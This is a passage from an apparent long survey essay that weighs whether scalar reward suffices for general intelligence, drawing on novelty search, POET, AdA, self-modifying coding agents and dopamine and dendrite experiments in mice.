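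With Qwen3-8B, SELF beat reward-trained GRPO by 4.1 percentage points on the customer-service tasks and by 3.57 on the coding tasks. SDPO, which does not predict the environment's responses, trailed GRPO by 2.3 and 7.14 points on the same tasks. Learning to predict the environment therefore seems to explain SELF's gains, much as reconstructing observations explained Dreamer's.

SELF does not show that an agent can do without reward altogether, because each task came with written instructions from which the pretrained model could already infer roughly what success would look like.

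### Which result would count against the broad version

An error message is an observation, because the environment produces it in response to the learner's action. Only the broad version of the learning claim allows the learner to train on it. If rich feedback from the environment raised the best performance the learner could reach, that would be evidence against the strict version and fit the broad one quite well. If it only sped up learning, that would be evidence against neither version. Neither version allows the critiques in Song and colleagues' experiment, because they came from a model trained on human text.

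SDPO also depends on human text, because the model has to understand the feedback before it can use it to teach itself. Its advantage over GRPO was largest on the larger Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO's score fell to zero within 20 steps on Qwen3-8B-Base, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. A network with random parameters could learn nothing from the words "division by zero". These experiments therefore can't show what rich feedback would do for a learner without human data.

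The artificial language of the string-rewriting experiment would make that test possible. The checking program could return the position of the first illegal step as a number, which requires no knowledge of human language. If an answer has 16 steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be at any of them, the position carries log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits. The experimenter would train one set of networks that had practised by themselves and another that had seen complete solutions. Half of each set would receive only the score, and the other half would also receive the position. All the networks could learn to predict the checker's responses.

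The broad version would gain support if the networks without examples caught up once they received the position of each mistake. It would lose support if, even with this feedback, they levelled off below the networks with examples and stayed there through another tenfold increase in training. The experimenter would have to get the same result with at least two quite different learning methods, because SDPO's failures show how easily a poor method can waste good feedback.

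## Comparing a fixed reward with open-ended search

Better feedback can help a learner reach its goal, but not if apparent progress leads away from it. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who criticize fixed objectives, think this usually happens with ambitious goals.

### How a measure of progress can mislead

Suppose the toy robot is one metre from its charger, with a wall in between, and the only door is ten metres behind the robot. If its score is its closeness to the charger, every step towards the door lowers the score. A robot that keeps only the changes that raise its score will stay at the wall. Researchers call such a score deceptive.

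Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested deception by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Each network drove the robot for a fixed time, and the highest-scoring networks produced the next ones. In objective search, the score was b − d, where d is the robot's final distance from the goal and b is a constant. In novelty search, the score was the average squared distance between the robot's final position x and the k nearest final positions of other robots:

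ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> dist(x, μ<sub>i</sub>)

The positions μ<sub>i</sub> come from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. The score does not depend on where the goal is. If k is 3, a robot that stops in a familiar dead end, 1, 2 and 3 units from the nearest positions, scores about 4.7. One that stops in an unexplored corridor, 10, 11 and 12 units from the nearest positions, scores about 122.

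| What the score rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs solved | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tried |
| Novelty of the final position | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as objective search. In the hard maze, where robots had to move well away from the goal before they could reach it, objective search did no better than chance.

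A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, which a defender of reward might prefer to closeness, would give every robot that had not yet arrived the same score. Evolution would then have to choose between those robots at random. The random-selection runs approximate this, and only four of them solved the hard maze.

The experiment is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because these robots learned nothing during a run. A learner that predicts future reward from each position could make much better use of its first success, but it would still need some reason to explore before then.

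Novelty search also depended on a human choice. Lehman and Stanley chose to measure novelty by a robot's final position. When they rewarded new distances from the goal instead, only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. Removing two outer walls let robots score well by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search then failed almost as often as objective search. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, though it did outperform objective search on a harder task, in which a two-legged robot had to learn to walk. Over 50 runs, its walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for objective search.

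### What counts as open-ended

A search can produce new things forever without producing anything worthwhile, so the critics need a stricter standard than novelty. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines one using an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or successive versions of an agent. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

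- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An open-ended sequence always has something ahead that the observer would find harder to predict from what they know now, but seeing more of the sequence always helps. For example, a good laboratory's papers are open-ended to a student reading them. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the noise's statistics, there is nothing new to learn. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it stays surprising but still isn't open-ended, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next.

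Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play would see nothing new as a Go program improved, and a beginner might soon be unable to learn from it. It also depends on how long the observer watches, since a system can be open-ended for a month and then stop producing anything new.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended for human observers, because it has to find solutions that people have not found. A fixed body of data cannot supply these indefinitely, since an observer who can model the data will eventually stop being surprised. People also seldom record the false starts and revisions that lead to a discovery, so it would be hard to collect data that could teach a model how to make discoveries. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the system must gather its own evidence, as scientists do. They classed the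 language models of 2024 as not open-ended because those models learned from fixed datasets. Today's models depend less on fixed datasets because they also learn from their own attempts.

This argument is plausible, but it does not count against a fixed reward. The paper's first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, which learned partly by playing itself. Its reward for winning never changed, yet it kept finding strategies that were new to human experts and could teach them something. The paper's definition of open-endedness is about what a system produces, while Stanley and Lehman's objection is about what guides its search. An open-ended system can have a fixed goal if something else, such as its opponent, keeps changing.

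### Systems that generate their own tasks

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system from Uber AI Labs that trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that it keeps changing. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three steps.

1. It makes random changes to existing courses and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, preferring the most unusual.
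2. It trains each walker on its own course, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty of 100 for falling.
3. It tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces any walker that a newcomer beats.

In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with low stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course. After further training there, it scored 349, while the crouching walker scored 309 with the same amount of training. The walker had learned a skill on the stumps that also raised its score on flat ground, but that it had not learned from the flat course's reward alone.

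The experimenters also trained new walkers directly on five of POET's hard courses. A score of 230 counted as success, but the best direct attempts scored between 13.6 and 39.6. Many of these walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. A curriculum that gradually made a flat course more like the target also failed on the harder courses. When the experimenters stopped POET from moving walkers between courses, it solved no course in the most difficult category.

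These comparisons favour POET in two ways. First, the targets were courses that POET had already solved, rather than courses chosen in advance. Second, the curriculum control received only as much training as POET used on the sequence of courses leading to each target, which apparently excludes POET's training on other branches. A fairer control would receive as much training as the whole POET run.

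Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) addressed another weakness in *Enhanced POET*. The original system described courses by a few hand-picked features, such as the height of stumps, so it ran out of new kinds of course. The new version can draw terrain of any shape. It treats a course as unusual if the walkers rank in an unusual order on it. For example, high stumps might favour a walker that lifts one leg. To measure progress, they counted the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every walker so far and that the system eventually solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, while the new version's was still rising at 60,000.

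Each walker still learned from an ordinary scalar reward. Even the new measure of unusualness is computed from the walkers' scores, so it could arguably fit the strict version of the learning claim as an automatic curriculum based on reward. POET is strong evidence that training only on the final task can fail, but much weaker evidence that learning from reward can fail.

#### One agent for many tasks

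POET produces specialists, whereas DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained a single network, AdA, on billions of tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA earns reward only while a stated goal is satisfied, such as two objects being close together. Certain objects turn into others when they meet. These rules may be hidden from AdA, so it has to experiment. It gets several tries at each task and keeps its memory between them, but its parameters don't change during a test.

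AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as people did on 30 hand-written tasks it had never seen. It comes closer than Dreamer's separate agents to the general ability the 2021 paper describes, and it learned without human demonstrations. It still had clear gaps. People could solve a task that required using one object to move another, but AdA could not, probably because XLand tasks almost never require this.

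Two automatic methods of choosing AdA's training tasks did far better than random selection. One kept tasks on which AdA's results, compared with those of an agent that did nothing, suggested that it could learn something. The other favoured tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. Both gradually moved to more complex tasks, although neither selected for complexity. Increasing the pool from 200 million to 25 billion tasks also helped, especially for a larger network.

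Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA was open-ended for about a month of training, after which new abilities became rarer. They attribute this to the limits of XLand and of the network, and expect POET to stop being open-ended too once its walkers can cross every possible terrain. If they are right, an environment can run out of new challenges before the search method reaches its own limits, and a test has to be able to distinguish the two causes.

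### Agents that rewrite their own code

Recent systems apply similar ideas to language-model agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own program while its language model stays fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies its test results, proposes an improvement and implements it in a copy of itself. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Any agent in the archive can be picked, but those with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to be.

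The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. It did better than both a version that always built on the latest agent and one in which the original agent made all the changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both the archive and the self-modification are essential. The archive result fits Stanley and Lehman's view that a poor solution may be a step towards a good one. But test scores still influence which agents the system picks, so the search aims for a higher score throughout, even though it keeps less successful attempts.

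The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by all its descendants. The score is meant to measure how useful the agent is as a stepping stone. If it works well, it weakens the claim that no score can identify stepping stones in time. People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing agents, and the system cannot change them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

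The gains in some newer ablations are small. *SelfSearch* (2026) presents a reward-free search for better coding agents. Hiding the records of earlier attempts lowered its average success on SWE-bench by 2.1 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. Having the original agent make every change lowered it by 1.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. *EnvOpt* (2026) presents a system that builds training environments for a language model and revises them in a loop. Each of its three components helped alone, and together they beat the best single one by 1.98 to 6.00 points on three benchmarks.

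*SPADE* (2026) has the most relevant ablations for the dispute about human data. One part of the system designs games and another learns by playing them. When the experimenters stopped training the designer and removed its memory of earlier games, the player ended up worse than when it started. When they removed only the memory, or only the text on which the designer based its games, the player still improved somewhat, but its performance peaked early and could later fall below the starting level. Self-generated tasks therefore do not guarantee lasting progress, and human text seems to help keep them useful.

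All of these agents rely on models trained on human text, including text about which problems people find interesting. Tests of these agents can show that an archive or a self-made curriculum is useful, but not whether open-ended search could reach general competence without human data.

### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley worry that a fixed target may also damage what a network learns, even when the network reaches the target. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), they suggest that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured when the network handles one idea in several unconnected places, and entangled when changing one feature changes others that should be independent.

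One study compared networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, without an agreed target. The others were trained by gradient descent to copy the finished picture. The outputs were nearly the same, but the Picbreeder networks were much better organised inside. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, for example, changing one connection could open and close the mouth. Similar changes to the networks trained to copy tended to distort the whole picture.

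If the same happens in large models, a model could score well on tests and still have a weakness that appears only when it has to learn or create something new. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that ordinary tests would miss this weakness because two networks can produce the same outputs in every case they normally encounter, yet respond differently when someone intervenes on the process that generates those cases.

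The evidence for this is still thin. The networks are tiny, and each draws one picture. Copying a picture differs from learning by reward because the network receives the right answer for every pixel. The Picbreeder networks also had human judges at every step and grew gradually from simple beginnings, either of which could explain their tidiness. A better experiment would use the same kind of network and the same training method with and without a fixed target, and measure how quickly each network learns a modified task.

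### Curiosity as part of the reward

Curiosity can itself be a reward, which gives defenders of reward a good reply to the maze experiment. Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote "Reward is enough", and his colleagues argued in 2010 that designers should separate the standard by which they judge an agent from the reward it learns from. An agent with limited time and memory may do better by the designer's standard if its reward includes something extra, such as a bonus for exploring.

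One can write the agent's reward as

R = r + λn

where r is the reward for the main goal, n is a novelty score and λ ≥ 0 sets how much novelty matters. With λ = 0 the agent pursues only the main goal, and with a very large λ it behaves almost like novelty search. The novelty score falls as the agent repeats itself, so it depends on the agent's history, but a scalar reward may do that. Novelty search is therefore no counterexample to the use of a single number. The disagreement is about whether a final goal should stay fixed and decide which novelty is worth having.

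Defenders can also argue that a rich world produces its own curriculum, because rivals improve and each new tool makes further tools possible. AlphaGo's self-play supports this. POET does too if the program that invents its courses counts as part of the world, since each walker is then an ordinary reward maximiser in a changing world. But Stanley and Lehman can count that program as part of the search, in which case POET supports their view, and no result from POET can settle which description to use.

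The two views therefore can't be told apart if defenders of scalar reward may choose λ after seeing the result, or move the source of new tasks into the environment whenever they need to. Both sides have to fix the main goal, the novelty score, λ and the boundary of the environment before training. The two views then imply different results when the main goal is removed. Exploration should become less productive if curiosity is valuable only as a means to that goal, whereas useful skills should keep appearing for longer if a fixed goal is itself the obstacle.

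### A test with three arms

A suitable world would resemble XLand or Minecraft, with hundreds of objects that combine to make others, but a program would choose the recipes at random. Nobody would then know in advance which objects are useful steps, so nobody could reward them by hand. The main goal would be to make one particular object that takes, say, at least twelve combinations.

The three arms use identical networks, including the same world model, and differ only in their reward.

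| Arm | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward | 1 for making the goal object, and 0 otherwise |
| Reward plus novelty | The same reward plus λn, with λ chosen in other worlds |
| Novelty alone | n |

The experimenter could set n to the amount by which the agent's predictions improve after it trains on what it has just seen. Raw prediction error would be worse, because it would reward the agent for watching random noise. The improvement falls to zero both for things the agent already understands and for things it can't learn, which fits Hughes and colleagues' definition quite well. The computing power used to calculate n should count towards each arm's budget. A fourth arm with random rewards would show how many skills appear by chance, as random selection did in the maze.

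The main measure is how long new, transferable skills keep appearing. Before training, a separate program should write a large set of test tasks, some in new layouts of the same world and some with new recipes. Each time the total computation used by an arm doubles, the experimenter gives ten copies of the agent a short, fixed amount of practice on each test task. A skill counts as new if at least eight of the ten copies master the task, an untrained network given the same practice does not, and no earlier version of the agent passed. The experimenter then plots the running total of new skills against computation used for at least ten runs of each arm.

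Wang and colleagues' count of solved courses is a useful model for this comparison, but no arm should invent the tasks it is scored on. Otherwise, it could raise its total by generating many trivial variations.

No person should choose the curriculum, whether by ordering the tasks, listing objects worth making or stepping in when an arm of the test gets stuck. That includes the inventors of the methods, who will know what their own arm needs. A language model should not choose it either, because it has learned from people which steps look promising. Hughes and colleagues recommend such models as guides for this reason, which is sensible engineering but would violate the broad version of the learning claim. *RSI-Env* (2026) partly meets this requirement by telling an agent to improve its own abilities and letting it choose the direction. The agent in this test should have the same freedom,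 but start with random parameters.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The fixed-reward arm gains skills for as long as the others | The strict version, if the world model also learned only from reward, and the view that a rich world supplies its own curriculum |
| Reward plus novelty lasts longest and makes the goal object most often | Singh's view of curiosity, and the broad version |
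| Novelty alone lasts longest, and also makes the goal object most often | Stanley and Lehman's view that the fixed goal gets in the way |
| Novelty alone reaches many new situations but gains few transferable skills | The view that exploration needs a goal, as in the maze without outer walls |

If an agent that seeks only novelty learns the most skills but rarely makes the goal object, the result would partly support both sides. It would suggest that open-ended search is better for learning many skills, that reward is better for reaching a chosen target, and that general intelligence requires both.

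If all the arms stop gaining skills at about the same time, the experimenter should add more objects and recipes and continue training. If every arm then starts to improve again, the world had too little left to learn, as in the original POET. If none does, the experimenter should try a larger network and, to rule out loss of plasticity, a freshly initialised one. A difference between the arms is evidence about the fixed goal only if it remains after these checks.

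A small version of this comparison is feasible. A full run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 processor cores in 2020, and most university computing centres could now do several dozen runs of that size.

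## Reading the brain's teaching signals

All the tests so far have used machines, and no machine yet has general intelligence. Brains are the only known example of it. Neuroscientists can now record some of the brain's teaching signals, which change the connections between neurons as an animal learns. They can also block a signal and see what the animal fails to learn.

This evidence is limited because the best experiments use mice and rats, while humans are the clearest example of general intelligence. The animals also come to the task with brains already shaped by evolution and by weeks or months of life, much as people come to a new video game with prior knowledge.

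### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

Some neurons deep in the brain release a chemical called dopamine into other areas, including the striatum, which helps animals choose actions and learn from the results. On the standard account, dopamine carries the same reward prediction error, δ, that the toy robot uses: the reward received plus any change in the forecast of future reward.

Suppose a tone always comes just before a drop of juice worth 1, with no discounting. At first the animal expects nothing, so δ is 0 at the tone and 1 at the juice. After training, the tone raises the forecast from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 at the tone and 0 at the juice. If the juice then doesn't arrive, δ is −1. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports this shift in 14 rats. Over six sessions, the dopamine response to food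 pellets shrank while the response to the sound that predicted them grew.

Vamplew and colleagues point out that on this account dopamine is not itself the reward, because a fully expected reward produces no extra dopamine. Other parts of the brain must work out how rewarding the juice is. We therefore can't tell how many rewards a brain has by counting its different dopamine signals.

### Teaching signals that ignore reward

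Some dopamine signals do not track reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Correct choices earned water. In the front of the striatum, dopamine rose when water came and dipped when it did not. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it did not respond to unexpectedly large or small rewards.

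The dopamine response in the tail of the striatum shrank as the mice learned. It grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the movement was the same. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the response is an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's habits predicted it. A simple version is 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the action. If a mouse turns left after 60% of high sounds, another left turn gives an error of 0.4. When that rises to 95%, the error falls to 0.05.

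This signal makes mice more likely to repeat a choice. When experimenters used light to release extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum as the mice chose one side, the mice came to favour that side over the session. Releasing extra dopamine at the time of the outcome had no such effect. The mice also did not seek out places where they received the stimulation, so it does not seem to have been pleasant.

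In the researchers' computer model, a learner with only this signal failed to learn the task because it began by choosing at random and kept repeating those choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors did learn the task, and one with both signals learned faster. Reward first makes the right choice more common, and repetition then turns it into a habit. The results in mice fitted this account. Switching off neurons in the tail had little effect early in training, but had a growing effect once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

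In another experiment, Greenstreet and colleagues destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum before they began training the mice. The nine mice with this damage learned more slowly than five controls and reached a lower maximum performance. This may mean that mice cannot learn the task as well from the other signals, or only that training ended too soon. The tail also receives dopamine in response to threats, so the damage removed more than the action signal. The finding may extend beyond mice, because in primates the dopamine neurons that supply the matching area don't respond to differences in reward either.

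#### Errors about neutral sounds

Costa and colleagues found a different kind of error in the areas where they had recorded reward prediction errors. Before any sound had been paired with food, their rats heard sound A followed by B, and sound C followed by D. Dopamine initially rose at every sound, but this response shrank with repetition. It shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they could not.

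Tests on two more groups of rats helped rule out simple boredom. When the experimenters reversed the order for five rats, so that B came before A and D before C, the responses to B and D returned at once. When they swapped the pairs for six others, so that D followed A and B followed C, the responses to B and D also returned, but more slowly. The rats had evidently learned which particular sound to expect.

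After B was later paired with food, control rats checked the food port more during A than during C, although neither A nor C had ever come with food. They had apparently combined "A leads to B" with "B leads to food". A learner that updated only on reward would have had no reason to store the link between A and B.

Costa and colleagues think it unlikely that new sounds are rewarding in themselves, as a defender of reward could argue, because animals trained in this way will not work to hear the sounds, and because the responses to A and C fell over time instead of growing as the response to a food cue does. A larger gap in their evidence is that they recorded dopamine while the rats learned the pairs but did not block it. Earlier experiments, which they cite, showed that dopamine activity was necessary and sufficient for this kind of learning, but not whether it carried an error or merely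 aided learning. Together, the two kinds of experiment make a good case that dopamine helps animals learn a model of the world.

Dopamine may not be needed for all such learning. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded up to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual areas of mice. Most of the neural changes in mice that learned a rewarded task also appeared in mice that saw the same images without reward. Similarly, Dreamer's world model depends much more on reconstructing observations than on predicting reward.

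### Several errors from a single reward

Even when dopamine tracks reward, different parts of the brain may receive different errors. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) showed mice a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen. The mice earned a drop of water if they turned a wheel in the direction that brought the pattern to the centre. The task stayed the same from the first day. Of 40 mice, 30 reached 70% accuracy, after a median of 3,376 trials over 19 days.

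Some mice learned what to do for each side, while others learned only one rule, such as "if the pattern is on the right, choose right; otherwise choose left". Both groups became about equally accurate. But in the one-rule mice, dopamine in the outer part of the striatum responded to patterns on the side the mouse had learned about, and hardly at all to patterns on the other side. After a correct choice on the other side, it responded to the water as if the water were unexpected.

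Suppose a mouse with the rule above is right 80% of the time when the pattern is on the left. A forecast that uses everything the mouse knows is 0.8, so the water should produce an error of 0.2. But the mouse has learned nothing about the left pattern itself, so a forecast based only on visible patterns is 0, and the error is 1. The dopamine signal matched this second, partial error.

Liebana and colleagues then released extra dopamine in this area when five trained mice made wrong choices. This made the mice less accurate on the side they had learned about and changed little else. Extra water after wrong choices affected every kind of trial. Dopamine in this area therefore accounts for only part of reward's effect on learning.

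To explain these results, the researchers built a small neural network with two pathways, one for the visible patterns and one for everything that stays the same from trial to trial. Each pathway learns from its own error, and an earlier layer learns from the total error. A network with only the total error could reproduce how the mice learned, but not the different effects of dopamine and water. Each of the three errors in the successful model is the same water reward minus a different forecast, so one scalar reward can produce several teaching signals.

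#### Blocking dopamine throughout training

In five more mice, light pulses suppressed dopamine release in this area at random moments on every day of training. After at least 4,300 trials, their accuracy was still around 50%, which is chance. But they developed a preference for one side, became faster and completed as many trials as other beginners, so they could move and were interested in the task.

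Ten of the 40 untreated mice also failed to learn in that many trials. If each treated mouse had the same 25% chance of failing, all five would fail about once in 1,000 experiments, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But 4,300 trials is only 1.3 times the median number that successful mice needed. The treated mice eventually began to respond at different speeds depending on the pattern, which is the first sign of learning in other mice, so they may have been learning very slowly.

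### Signals for individual neurons

Dopamine spreads over large groups of neurons, so it is an imprecise teaching signal. When a mouse earns a reward, millions of its neurons have just been active, and most had nothing to do with its success. Working out which ones to change is called the credit assignment problem. Artificial neural networks solve it with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts the connection accordingly. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from a single broadcast signal works but is inefficient.

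His group tested whether neurons also receive individual signals. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) first described the experiment as a preprint, and Nature published it in February 2026. Researchers normally don't know which neurons should change when an animal learns a skill, so the group chose eight or ten neurons in each mouse and used their activity to rotate a striped pattern. Activity in half of them, the plus neurons, turned the pattern towards a target angle, while activity in the rest, the minus neurons, turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received sugar water.

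The researchers set the target so that a mouse's ordinary brain activity would reach it about half the time. Over 14 days, six mice raised their success rate to more than three quarters, mainly by reducing the activity of the minus neurons.

The teaching signals seem to arrive at the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives input. Francioni and colleagues compared activity in the far dendrites with activity near the cell body. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendrites of plus neurons were more active than expected from activity near the cell body, and those of minus neurons were less active. The reverse was true when the pattern was moving away. All six mice showed this relationship. A single signal broadcast to all the neurons would have pushed both groups in the same direction.

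In other mice, the experimenters used light to activate neurons that inhibit the far dendrites. The individual signals disappeared and learning was disrupted. This is good evidence that the dendrites matter, but the treatment also made the neurons less active overall, which alone could interfere with learning. The researchers partly allowed for this by setting the target while the light was on. They also acknowledge that the dendritic activity may help the brain control the pattern from moment to moment as well as change its connections.

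### What many signals can and cannot refute

A brain with many teaching signals could still be maximising a single reward, as the game with the striped pattern shows. Suppose the score is the average activity of four plus neurons minus the average activity of four minus neurons. Raising one plus neuron's activity by 1 raises the score by 0.25, and raising one minus neuron's activity by 1 lowers it by 0.25. Increasing that one score therefore requires opposite instructions for the two groups. Backpropagation likewise gives each connection in AlphaZero its own instruction, although AlphaZero has only one reward.

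Francioni and colleagues call their signals "vectorized" because each neuron gets its own, which has nothing to do with vector reward.

The experiments therefore refute the idea that the brain learns from only one broadcast signal. Whether they count against the learning claim depends on where each signal comes from.

| Teaching signal | What produces it | Strict version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
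| Reward prediction error | Reward and a forecast from all cues | Consistent | Consistent |
| Partial reward prediction error | The same reward and a forecast from some cues | Consistent | Consistent |
| Action prediction error | The animal's own actions | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Error about a neutral sound | The animal's observations | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Signals for individual neurons | Unknown, but related to progress in the task | Consistent if they derive from reward | Consistent |

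The signals for individual neurons might not come from reward at all. The mice could see the pattern turning, so their brains may have learned to reduce its distance from the target angle. Training mice without the pattern would help settle this.

The two inconsistent entries show that brains do not learn the way the strict version describes, but not that a learner restricted to reward would fail, since Greenstreet and colleagues' model learned its task without the action signal. None of the five entries contradicts the broad version, as expected, because Silver and colleagues allow for extra signals drawn from experience.

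### Hunger, thirst and birdsong

The broad version is harder to support when it comes to the reward itself. Vamplew and colleagues hold that no single objective can replace an animal's many drives. Even for salt, an animal has separate sensors in the mouth, gut and blood. They accept that one region at the front of the brain may compare different goods on a common scale, but the values on that scale keep changing, with food valued more when the animal is hungry and water when it is thirsty.

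But a fixed formula can still combine the drives into a scalar reward, such as H × food + T × water, where H and T are the animal's current hunger and thirst. The many sensors show that the reward has many inputs, but not that the brain keeps them separate when it learns. The four dopamine and dendrite experiments can't settle this either, because each used only one kind of reward. Two used water, one used food pellets and one used sugar water.

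A better test would be to teach mice one action for food and another for water while blocking a signal thought to carry only the value of water. If the mice learned the food action normally but not the water action, and were as thirsty as usual, that would be strong evidence for separate teaching signals. If both kinds of learning suffered equally, that would suggest the brain combines the values of food and water before it learns.

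Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose model of the brain Vamplew and colleagues draw on, gives a different argument for separate signals. His example is a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the song needs more reward for singing well, but the part that decides how to spend the day needs more reward for practising when the song is still bad. One signal cannot do both jobs, so Byrnes argues that each part should have its own, and he says evolution found this solution.

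A far-sighted bird would practise singing even with a single reward. Suppose foraging is worth 5 a day, bad singing 2 and good singing 9, and the bird needs 30 days of practice. Over 395 days, foraging brings 1,975, while practising for 30 days and then singing well for a year brings 3,345. But a young bird has never sung well, so it has no experience from which to forecast the 9 and might give up long before discovering it. Byrnes's example therefore raises a real difficulty for the learning claim, much like the one the toy robot faces in a long corridor, but does not count against the demand claim.

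Byrnes also argues that reward should not train perception. If the fright of seeing a dangerous spider trained the whole brain to make such frights rarer, an easy solution would be to stop noticing spiders. A brain avoids this wishful thinking if its perception learns from whether its predictions come true. This is a strong argument against the strict version, at least where the reward depends on the animal's interpretation of what it sees. Sutton's view of world models already allows for it.

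Sutton would find the bird harder to accept. Its brain contains an inborn mechanism for judging song, and on a list of a machine's inputs, that mechanism would count as a hand-set reward for an intermediate step, which both versions forbid. The defender's best reply is that nobody set it by hand, because evolution produced it to serve a single outer goal.

### Whether evolution's fitness is the reward

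Singh's distinction between the standard for judging an agent and the reward it learns from explains how an outer goal could produce inner rewards. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give each whole life a single score called fitness, which stands for reproductive success. The best reward function is then

r* = argmax<sub>r</sub> E[F(h<sub>r</sub>)]

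where h<sub>r</sub> is the life of an agent that learns from reward function r, F is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over the environments in which the agent might find itself. The agent never sees F. It learns only from r, which may reward eating, playing or exploring if agents that enjoy those things tend to have more descendants.

This fits biology well. A squirrel cannot count its descendants, and they are born too late for it to learn from them. Silver and colleagues nevertheless list reproductive success, along with satisfying hunger and avoiding pain, as rewards that a squirrel might be maximising. A squirrel can learn from hunger and pain during its life, whereas reproductive success can only affect which squirrels' genes survive.

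A defender may still call fitness the scalar reward. Evolution produced general intelligence without human examples, so on this reading the learning claim already has one success. Byrnes thinks this reading makes the claim trivial, and he is largely right, because the concession weakens the defender's position in three ways.

The learner is now a whole line of descent rather than a single animal, so its input includes the lives of all the ancestors, over hundreds of millions of years. The 3,376 trials that a typical mouse needed to learn its wheel task are only a tiny last part of that input. Copying this process would require a developer to search over populations of agents, as Oh and colleagues did on a small scale to discover a learning rule. Nobody knows how much computing power such a search would need to reach general intelligence.

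The claim also no longer predicts anything about a single agent that starts with random parameters and learns from reward, which is the case most experiments test. Such an agent could fail every time without contradicting what evolution achieved.

Finally, the rival views become almost impossible to rule out, because inborn drives, inborn knowledge and separate signals for different parts of the brain would all count as products of the one outer reward. Someone who thinks general intelligence needs built-in structure could accept all of this and add that engineers may build the structure in directly instead of waiting for evolution to find it.

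If evolutionary fitness does not count as the reward, the reward must be whatever teaches the animal during its life. The brain is then evidence that reward works together with prediction, habit and many inherited mechanisms. Defenders of the claim that scalar reward is enough should say which kind of reward they mean before they cite animals as support.

### Blocking one signal for long enough

To find out whether a learner needs a signal, an experimenter should block it from the first day of training and continue until the learner has either acquired the skill or clearly stopped improving. If the learner acquires the skill late, the signal affects only sample efficiency. If it never does, or levels off below learners that have the signal, the signal affects how skilled the learner can become.

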